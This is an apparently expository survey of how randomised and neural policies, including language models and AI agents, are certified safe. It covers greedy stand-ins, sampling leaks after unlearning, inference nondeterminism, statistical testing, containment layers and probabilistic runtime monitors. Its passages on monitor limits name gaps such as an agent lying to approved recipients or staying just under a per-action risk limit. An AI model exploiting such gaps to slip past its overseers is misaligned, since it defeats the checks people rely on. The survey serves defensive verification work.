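If the device draws once per encounter, it in effect picks one of two certified pairs of controllers at the start of the run, so avoidance and caps carry over. If it draws again at every step, the robots still agree at each moment, but both may change sides when they are halfway past each other. The pairs of controllers then need a common invariant, just as single controllers do under a per-step draw.

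The guarantee also depends on both robots reading the device correctly. If one misses the signal in 1% of encounters and flips its own coin instead, the robots collide in 0.5% of encounters.

### When the environment is uncertain

So far the transition probabilities have been known. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities, and a policy's value is its result under the least favourable ones. Here too, checking deterministic controllers can give the wrong worst case, but any error makes the worst case look worse than it is.

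Grand-Clément gives a small example. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the system returns to the start. The two possible environments differ in which action leads to the good state, and the policy must be chosen without knowing which environment it will face. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, which always leads to the bad state in one of the environments, so its worst-case value is 0. A policy that picks the first action with probability x gets, in the worst case, a share min{x, 1−x} of the highest possible return, so picking each action with probability 1/2 guarantees half of that return.

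Memory helps further because the first outcome reveals which environment the policy is in. The table gives the worst-case returns when each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | 0 |
| Fair coin at every visit | 2.37 |
| Fixed first guess, corrected after the first outcome | 3.84 |
| Random first guess, corrected after the first outcome | 4.29 |

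No deterministic policy does better than 3.84 in the worst case, whatever its memory, because its first guess is wrong in some environment. The theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues guarantees a deterministic policy at least as good as a stochastic one in a single given system. It does not apply here, because a policy that suits one environment may fail in the other.

The best probability can also be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, both deterministic memoryless policies again have a worst-case value of 0, and the best random one picks the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. A verifier that tries only fractions will come close to this policy but never test it exactly.

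Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the policy faces one of several partially observed systems without knowing which. They compare this to a game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds, and infer from the similarity that good controllers will have to randomise.

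How much a random draw is worth depends on whether the environment responds before or after it. Let Vᵢ(P) be the value of component i in environment P, and suppose the policy draws component i with probability wᵢ at the start of the run. If the environment is settled before the draw, the policy guarantees the left-hand side of

$$\min_P \sum_i w_i\, V_i(P) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i \min_P V_i(P).$$

If the environment can respond to the result of the draw, the policy guarantees only the right-hand side, which is the average of the components' guarantees. When a fair coin picks between the two actions in Grand-Clément's example, the left-hand side is half the highest possible return and the right-hand side is 0.

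With a start-of-run draw, separate worst-case certificates for the components are therefore valid whether the environment moves before or after the draw. They are exact if it moves after the draw, but may be far too pessimistic if it moves before it. The inequality also holds for hazard probabilities, with the maximum in place of the minimum and the inequality sign reversed. For example, if an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a corridor, always going left and always going right each have a worst-case crash rate of 100%, but a coin toss between them crashes in half of runs if nobody moves the obstacle after the toss.

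Rock-paper-scissors shows the same dependence on timing. An opponent who knows that a player always chooses rock will win every round. If the player chooses uniformly at random, the opponent wins a third of the rounds, even if they know the odds. But an opponent who sees each choice before making their own will win every round, whatever the odds. Chatterjee and colleagues find that timing also matters in games on graphs. Deterministic strategies do essentially as well as random ones when players take turns and see everything, but when players move simultaneously, a random strategy may win with probability 1 even though no deterministic strategy does.

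In a middle case, the environment may change at every step but must be fixed before the policy draws each action. In Grand-Clément's example, the fair coin still guarantees half of the highest possible return. Correcting the first guess no longer works, because what the policy learned from one outcome may be false at the next visit.

An engineer has to decide which of these cases applies before relying on a random draw. Weather does not respond to a robot's random draw, but another driver may react to the robot's first movement. If the draws come from a pseudorandom generator, an attacker who knows the seed can compute all of them in advance. The policy then has only the guarantee of the deterministic controller that the seed selects.

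## What happens when a neural policy is checked through a deterministic stand-in?

A stochastic neural policy usually contains far too many deterministic controllers to check them all. Verifiers and evaluators therefore often check only one, such as the controller that always takes the network's most probable action, and treat the result as if it applied to the whole policy. That result can be badly misleading; in one published test, the policy always collides even though its deterministic stand-in never does.

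### Keeping only the most probable action

In an early direct comparison, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained neural policies by reinforcement learning on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. Avoidance is the grid game described earlier, with two moving obstacles.

For each policy, they compared two Markov chains, one that keeps only the most probable action in each state and one that keeps every action the policy might take. They also analysed each game without a policy, which gives an upper bound for all policies. The table shows the results, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

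| Property | Most probable action | All the policy's actions | Bound for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses safely | 0.70 (123) | 0.70 (496) | 1 (496) |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1 (21) | 1 (272) | 1 (272) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0 (8,192) | 1 (40,960) | 1 (40,960) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625) | 0.84 (15,625) | 1 (15,625) |

In Crazy Climber, the stand-in meets an avoidance requirement that the trained policy is certain to violate. The 1 in that row does not mean that the policy plays badly, because the property has no time limit. If a collision remains possible from every state that a finite system can reach before colliding, the probability of ever colliding is 1. A policy with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step would collide in only about 1% of runs within 100 steps, but its probability of ever colliding would still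 be 1. A property with a time limit, like the one in Avoidance, would have been more informative.

The state counts point to a more general problem. In all four tests, the stochastic policy could reach as many states as the game has under any policy. This is what one would expect from the way networks usually produce probabilities. The network gives each action a a score z_a, and the softmax function converts the scores:

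$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

A softmax policy gives every action some probability in every state, because an exponential is never zero. Training can therefore make a hazard unlikely but can't make it unreachable. The policy is guaranteed to avoid the hazard only if no policy could reach it from the same starting state. Otherwise, an engineer has to remove actions to get that guarantee, for instance by setting small probabilities to zero or adding a shield.

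### When the two checks agree

In Freeway and Avoidance, the two checks gave the same probabilities, although the stochastic policy reached 4 to 25 times as many states as its deterministic stand-in. Gross and Spieker do not say whether this is because traffic and obstacles matter more there than the agent's choices, or because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

The corridor robot shows how large these errors can be. If it goes fast with probability 49% on each attempt, its true chance of ever falling is 5.5%, but the stand-in never falls because the robot's most probable action is slow. If the probability of going fast rises to 51%, the true risk rises only to 5.7%, but the stand-in now always goes fast and falls in 10% of runs. The stand-in can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, and a tiny change in the network can switch it from one to the other.

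Splicing widens the gap. In the two-step example, a policy that picks action a with probability 51% at every step fails in 49.98% of rounds, while its stand-in, which always picks a, never fails.

Agreement on one property is also weak evidence of agreement on others. Two controllers that both cross the road in 70% of runs may take different amounts of time to do it, or fail in different traffic. An engineer can find out whether the shortcut is accurate for a given property only by running the full check it was meant to replace. In Crazy Climber, the shortcut took 146 seconds and the full check took 1,313.

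A certificate for the deterministic stand-in applies exactly to the policy in use if engineers deploy the stand-in itself and the deployed software always takes the same action in the same state.

### What one seed certifies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, from the same research group, checks language models as controllers after fixing their random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random choices. For each reachable state, the group's tool sends the model a prompt describing it, reads an action from the reply and adds the states that the action can lead to. If the reply contains no valid action, the tool can use a default action. The model checker Storm then analyses the finished chain.

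The group tested five small open models on three tasks. In Taxi, the model must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with policies trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

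| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is less impressive than it looks, because the model meets the avoidance requirement without ever reaching the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start. On this grid, the only way to stay within four cells without risking a hole is to push upwards from every cell of the top row and slide left and right along the edge forever.

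Generating replies took most of the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while the other models needed at most 14 seconds.

The group notes that its method covers only deterministic, memoryless policies. Exactly verifying a model that samples its replies would require the probabilities of the possible replies, and Ollama, the program the group used to run the models, didn't provide them.

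A fixed seed selects one deterministic controller. Frozen Lake has 11 cells in which the agent must act, with four actions in each, so there are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, memoryless deterministic controllers. If a model picks its most likely action with probability 90% in every cell, independently, only 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% of seeds produce the controller that takes the most likely action everywhere.

The certificate also depends on how the deployed software uses the seed. The tool controls the seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. If the deployed system restores the certified seed before every query, it runs the certified controller. If it draws a new seed for each run and restores that one before every query, it randomly picks one of many controllers at the start of the run, and the group checked only one of them. If it sets the seed once and lets the random numbers continue,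 the reply in a given cell can change from one visit to the next. The system can then mix the behaviour of different controllers, even if it started from the certified seed.

### Greedy answers and sampled answers

Most evaluations of language models do not build a Markov chain, but they often use the same shortcut by testing the model with greedy decoding. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while deployed systems usually sample. Even when the model is confident at each step, sampling may rarely produce the greedy reply. If the top token has a probability of 95% at each of 200 steps, sampling reproduces the whole greedy reply about once in 28,500 attempts, although many of the other replies may mean the same thing.

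Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget everything about Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the alteration had worked. But Scholten and colleagues then sampled 1,024 answers to each question and computed a 99% confidence upper limit on the probability of a leak. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. It exceeds 10% only if about 80 or more of the 1,024 answers leak, so the caution of the bound can't explain the result.

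They also gave three models 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and the sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy ones. They acknowledge that the method describes a model's replies only to the prompts tested.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examines how leakage grows with the number of samples. It uses a benchmark about invented authors, whom a model can know only from its training. The table shows the average probability that at least one of k sampled answers reveals a fact the model should have forgotten. NPO is a common unlearning method.

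| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| The same model after NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Trained without the authors to be forgotten | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The model in the last row never saw the facts, but in 128 attempts it produces the right answer to 62.2% of the questions, presumably by guessing. A rising leak rate is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers the facts. The gap between the last two rows is better evidence, and it grows from 3.7 percentage points for one answer to 12.3 for 128.

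Their data also contain a clear example of agreement by cancellation. In one test, 19% of greedy answers leaked, against an average of 20.5% of sampled answers, so greedy decoding looks like a good stand-in. But the questions that had passed the greedy test now leaked 10.7% of the time, and those that had failed it leaked only 62.4% of the time:

$$0.81 \times 10.7\% + 0.19 \times 62.4\% \approx 20.5\%.$$

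An evaluator who saw only the totals would have marked four fifths of the questions as safe and missed a leak rate of more than one in ten.

Temperature and top-p control how a model samples. Temperature divides every score before the softmax. If two tokens have scores 2 apart, the less probable one has a 12% chance at temperature 1 and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.2. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, as few as it takes for their probabilities to reach p, and removes the rest. On the invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage hardly grew with more samples when p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but appeared even at temperature 0.2 when p was 1. In Markov chain terms, top-p can remove states from the reachable set, while a low positive temperature only makes them less likely.

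Sampling doesn't always make a model look less safe. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label varied across temperatures and seeds. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where it made up 3.0% of replies, perhaps because replies became less coherent.

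Greedy results were also easier to reproduce. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply had the same label as the majority of five greedy replies for 98.7% of requests, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. However, a greedy test measures the greedy controller, which may not be the one that users interact with.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, a model decodes greedily and the seed should make no difference. But when Larsen compared the five greedy replies to each request, they were identical for only 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. The labels also varied for 5 to 12% of requests, though some of that variation came from the judge model that assigned them. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen gave five identical replies.

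The cause is how computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the sum has too many digits to store, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and a language model performs a vast number of them for every token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digits can change the greedy choice when the two best tokens have almost equal scores.

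Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced most of the variation to changes in batch size. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software changes the order of its additions to suit the size of the batch. An identical batch gives identical results, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed graphics processors, whose parallel units may finish in a different order each time.

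The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

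This consistency slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 61.5% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them afterwards and redoing those that fail, so that the extra work falls mainly on the requests that need reproducible answers.

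A fixed seed does not solve the problem, because it controls only the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats reproducible arithmetic as a separate requirement. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding shifts the token probabilities, so it can also affect models that sample. According to research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the number and type of processors and the number format also affect the output. A certificate obtained by running a model on one lightly loaded machine may therefore not hold for the same model, prompt and seed on a busy server.

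This variation is harder to verify than an ordinary random draw because its probabilities are unknown. They depend on the server's other users, so the formulas for mixing controllers with known weights don't apply. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the hardware the same and using calculations that don't depend on the batch. Otherwise, the proof has to cover every action that any batch could produce in each state, as a common invariant does.

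### Rare failures over many uses

A stand-in that never fails may replace a policy that fails very rarely, and whether that matters depends on how often people use the policy. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n uses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is exactly 1, but some sets of 10,000 uses contain several failures and about 37% contain none.

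| Uses | Chance of at least one failure at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures this rare. It gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

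| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe under greedy decoding, but they are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 samples. One greedy reply therefore can't rule out harmful replies. The comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

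Angell and colleagues used an automatic classifier to decide which replies were harmful, and its mistakes add up over repeated samples just as the model's do. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request. The Olmo result of 17.9% suggests that the classifier did much better than that. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate above 2 in 100,000 would by itself have produced a higher figure. But the classifier may make more mistakes on other models' replies.

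Real requests do not all carry the same risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of the formula in which request i has its own failure probability pᵢ:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i).$$

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to fail. Suppose users send 10,000 different requests once each. One fails half of the time, and each of the others fails 5 times in 100,000. The average failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure is about 70%. An evaluation that happened to leave out the bad request would underestimate the average by half.

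The arithmetic also assumes that uses are independent, but a fixed seed can make them dependent. Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt for 1 seed in 10,000, and 10,000 users send that prompt. If the system draws a new seed for each user, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees a failure. If it draws one seed and restores it before every query, there is a 99.99% chance that no user sees a failure and a 0.01% chance that all 10,000 do.

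## How can the randomised policy itself be certified?

An engineer can also certify the randomised policy directly, without analysing its components. For a small finite system, a model checker can compute the exact risk from the Markov chain that the policy induces. This fails when the system has too many states to list, or a continuum of them, as most systems with neural policies do. The table compares five other methods.

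| Route | What it assumes | What it proves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group states and bound the action probabilities in each group | An exact model of the environment | A cap on the risk within k steps, from every start | Bounds loosen and computing time grows with k |
| Group states by yes-or-no conditions | An exact model, and a policy that never randomises | A cap on the risk over runs of any length | The number of groups and of routes to failure |
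| Test whole runs | Test runs that resemble real use | A cap that holds with a stated confidence | Rare failures need very many runs |
| Verify the software that carries out the actions | Every effect passes through that software | Forbidden effects never happen, whatever the policy does | Only effects that the software can recognise |
| Bound each action's risk from error rates | Known error rates for the tools involved | A cap on the risk of each proposed action | Bounds loosen on long runs |

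### Bounding the action probabilities over a group of states

Bacci and Parker certify neural policies that draw their actions from a softmax. The systems they study have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and deterministic environments, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

The method first covers the states with finitely many groups, each a simple shape such as a rectangle or an octagon. Within each group, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest scores that the network gives each action. The softmax turns these scores into limits on the action probabilities. The upper limit for an action uses its own highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions.

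Take a car that can brake or coast, and a group of states in which it is close behind another car. Over this group, the score for coasting ranges from 0 to 0.5 and the score for braking from 1 to 2. The probability of coasting is then at most

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{1}} \approx 37.8\%$$

and at least 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 11.9%. If the gap between the two limits exceeds a chosen threshold, the method samples 1,000 states from the group to find a good place to cut, splits the group in two and tries again.

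The method also finds, for each group g and action a, a group g_a that contains every state to which the action can lead. What remains is a finite Markov decision process with intervals in place of exact probabilities, and value iteration can find its worst case. Groups that contain a failure state have the value 1. All others start at 0, and after k rounds their value is

$$V_k(g) = \max_{p} \sum_a p_a\, V_{k-1}(g_a),$$

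where p ranges over all probabilities that respect the intervals and add up to 1. If coasting leads to a group with a bound of 20% and braking to one with a bound of 1%, the car's bound is 0.378 × 20% + 0.622 × 1% ≈ 8.2%.

No state in the group can have a higher risk than this, because the policy's real probabilities always lie inside the intervals. But the real risk may be much lower, because the highest score for coasting and the lowest for braking may occur in different states, and the groups may include states that the car can never enter.

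Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In most cases they chose the largest number of steps they could check within three hours.

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on the risk | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 7 | 3.1% | 152 |
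| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 69 |

The risk bound depends heavily on how the states are grouped. For the car, the fastest setting finished in 29 minutes but gave a bound of 62%. The true risk was at most 3.1%, so almost all of the 62% came from the grouping rather than the policy.

### Grouping states by conditions

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the network always takes the same action in the same state but the outcome of an action is random. Where the model leaves open which of several outcome distributions applies, the paper assumes the least favourable one. The systems are finite but have far too many states to list.

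A predicate is a condition that a state either meets or does not, such as x + y ≤ 1. States that meet the same predicates form a group. The method starts with a single predicate, "this state is unsafe", which gives two groups. One group can lead to another if the network's own choice of action leads from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If the highest failure probability in this simplified system is below the limit, the policy is safe.

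Otherwise the method collects the most probable routes to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether they are real. A route may be impossible in the environment, or the network may choose a different action somewhere along it. The routes may also each be real but begin in different starting states, so that their probabilities can't be added together. For example, two routes of 6% each add up to more than a limit of 10%, but if they start in different states, no run faces a risk of more than 6% from them. If the routes fail this check, the method adds predicates that separate the states it had treated as the same and starts again. In principle it always finishes, because there are only finitely many states to separate.

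Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of task and network. In one task, blocks sometimes drop on the table, and too many blocks on the table count as a failure. In another, tiles of a sliding puzzle may slip into forbidden positions, and in a third, a truck may drop its packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the method determined the policy's failure probability from its worst starting state to within five percentage points in 16 cases. In ten of those, it proved that this probability was at least 95%. In the other six, the probability was between 17% and 41%. In ten of the 16 cases where the method did not reach this precision, it established only that the probability was between 10% and 100%.

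Five general-purpose model checkers did far worse, running out of time or memory on every case except one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new method in less than 80. But Vinzent and colleagues had to translate the networks into the model checkers' own languages, and they describe their translation as straightforward, so a more sophisticated one might improve the model checkers' results.

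The two methods deal with different kinds of randomness. Bacci and Parker's method verifies policies that choose actions at random, but only for a limited number of steps and in a deterministic environment. Vinzent and colleagues' method handles random environments and runs of any length, but the policy is deterministic. Neither set of experiments combines a randomised policy with a random environment.

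If a stochastic policy picks among a few deterministic networks with fixed odds at every step, it should be possible to move that random choice into the environment. The environment would make the draw and store the result in the state, and a combined deterministic controller would read the stored number and run the matching network. This requires a larger network and an extra variable, and Vinzent and colleagues did not try it. The method does not directly apply to a softmax policy, because its odds change from state to state, while each action in their models has fixed outcome probabilities.

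### Testing whole runs

Testing avoids the problem of size altogether. A test run of the finished policy includes its draws, its memory and the chance events in the environment, and the tester does not need to know how any of them work. A policy with failure rate p passes n independent runs with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

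If a policy completes n runs without failing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 clean runs for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of one in a million requires about three million clean runs, and no number of runs can prove that the policy will never fail.

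A policy that sometimes fails needs more runs to certify, especially if its failure rate is close to the limit. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that the number of runs grows with one over the square of the gap between the failure rate and the limit. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, a policy that fails in 0.5% of runs needs about 1,100 runs for an even chance of passing, while one that fails in 0.9% of runs needs about 27,000.

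*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies this to a policy that switches between controllers. A simulated car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. The basic controller that drives it ignores the other vehicles, so it fails in 46% of runs. When the next state looks dangerous, one of five neural controllers takes over. Each has a learned estimate of how safe a state is, and the policy picks the controller with the highest estimate.

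| Controller that takes over in danger | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8% |
| Member 2 | 22% |
| Member 3 | 2% |
| Member 4 | 4% |
| Member 5 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing again at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping its choice until the danger passes | 6% |

Tabbara and colleagues first calibrate each member's estimates on 10,000 sampled states. They acknowledge that switching can change which states the car enters, and the calibration is valid only if those states resemble the sampled ones. This probably affected member 2. Its calibration made it so cautious that it took over far from any danger, in situations that had been rare in its training, and it then often drove badly.

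They therefore certify the finished ensemble by its own runs, not by its members' records. If k of N runs fail, the estimated probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, with mean (N−k)/(N+1). With k = 0, this gives the 3/n rule again. When the ensemble chose a member at every step, it failed in two of 50 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 12% at 95% confidence. The observed rate of 4% is therefore a weak certificate, and 50 runs are too few to rank the ensemble against its better members.

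Any such certificate depends on the situations in the test. Suppose a policy fails only in one situation, which occurs in 0.1% of test runs, and fails there half the time. Its overall failure rate in testing is 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. The resulting certificate of "below 0.1%" is correct for the test conditions, but if the same situation makes up 20% of real use, the policy fails in 10% of real runs.

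An engineer who can bound the difference between test and use can still bound the failure rate in use. If no starting situation is more than ρ times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ρ times the failure rate in the tests. In the example ρ is 200, so the certificate guarantees only a rate below 20%. But often nobody knows ρ. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates for AI agents that attempt multi-step tasks rest on assumptions about how results transfer to use, and that audits do not test those assumptions.

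The runs must also be independent, so they cannot all share one random seed, and any change to the policy calls for new tests.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the policy does

A guarantee that does not depend on the policy needs no retesting when the policy changes. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove such guarantees for AI agents, language models that use software to read files, call tools or send data. They verify the layer of ordinary software that carries out the model's actions, not the model itself.

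The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action the layer accepts. The first part of the proof describes an idealised layer and shows that it follows the safety rules for every possible sequence of actions. The second part shows that each step of the real layer corresponds to a permitted step of the idealised one. By induction, no sequence of actions can make the real layer break a rule.

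This resembles a common invariant for every possible controller. It covers controllers that randomise at the start of a run or at each step, and controllers with memory of any size. It also covers randomness with unknown probabilities, such as rounding differences on a busy server, because the proof does not use probabilities.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small program for building agents. Their layer accepts four kinds of action and enforces three rules. The agent may read files only inside a given folder, call only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

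The guarantee holds only if the agent can't affect the world except through the layer. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or anything the rules allow, so a layer that lets the agent run arbitrary commands guarantees very little. Even an agent confined to one folder can read a confidential file left there.

Wrong rules are also a danger. In one experiment, a language model was given a template and had to write the specification for a second agent, whose actions did not fit that template. The model left the relevant record empty, so the safety rule applied to nothing and was vacuously true. The proof succeeded, and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks.

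Moon and Varshney name truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation as requirements the method cannot verify, because they depend on what the model's words mean. For example, the layer can stop an email to an unapproved address but not a lie in an email to an approved one. The method also cannot express a cap on probability or a requirement that the agent finish its task, so a layer that refused every action would satisfy all three of PocketFlow's rules.

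### Bounding violations without assuming independence

Many useful rules depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks such rules while the agent is running. Before each action, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the action breaks a rule, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

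In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these three events are independent, the probability of a leak is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 27.2\%.$$

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only on sensitive files, so data from A would survive with probability 0.1 rather than 0.09. That might also happen only when B is harmless, so the two dangers would never overlap. The probability of a leak would then be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Under a rule that blocks risks of 30% or more, the monitor stops the action, while a monitor that assumed independence would allow it.

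The gap can be much wider if an agent runs the same removal tool twice. If the two attempts failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure may be close to 10%.

Finding the exact worst case requires searching every way the facts could depend on one another, and each added fact doubles the size of that search. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This simplified problem allows every possible form of dependence and some impossible ones, so its answer is never too low.

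The monitor was tested on recorded runs of two kinds of agent, with randomly generated probabilities. An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. With a 20% limit on 197 recorded runs of command-line agents, the monitor caught every violation and blocked nothing else, in about 0.2 seconds per run. Random simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of them. The test left out the more complicated runs because computing the exact answer for comparison would have taken too long.

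Assuming independence can also lead simulation to overestimate the risk. This happened when the files were known to be either all sensitive or all non-sensitive, or at least to tend that way. Only 61% of the actions that simulation blocked at the 20% limit were true violations, compared with 98% for the new monitor.

Long runs are the main weakness. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the risk of including a sensitive file is 100%, because in the worst case there is always exactly one sensitive file among them. The risk would be 63% if the files were independent and 1% if they were all sensitive together. Without information about how the files' sensitivities are related, no method can rule out a risk of 100%.

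The monitor also needs a description of each tool's effects in advance, which is impossible for scripts that an agent writes as it works. It depends on attackers being unable to raise the tools' error rates, and it can enforce only rules that follow from the recorded tool calls. Like the containment layer, it cannot check whether a message is honest. Because it limits the risk of each action separately, an agent that takes many actions just below the limit may still be likely to break a rule eventually.

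*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case calculation to several agents working in sequence, using failure rates measured in tests. *AI Harness* (2026) adds up limits on each step's failure risk, much as the risks of joined segments add up, and this too works without assuming independence. But each limit must hold after every possible history, so a frequency observed in one experiment is not enough to justify it.

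### What existing tools can verify

Most tools for verifying neural policies do less than any of this. Marzari and colleagues found that only three of the main methods they compared analyse whole runs. The only method they list for transformers, the type of network behind language models, is not one of the three, and they do not consider it ready for reinforcement learning.

Researchers can use shared benchmarks to compare tools that verify single decisions, and these comparisons show how much longer exact methods can take. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe advice. A sampling method mapped 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Methods that verify whole runs have no standard benchmarks, so nobody can say with much confidence which of them is best.

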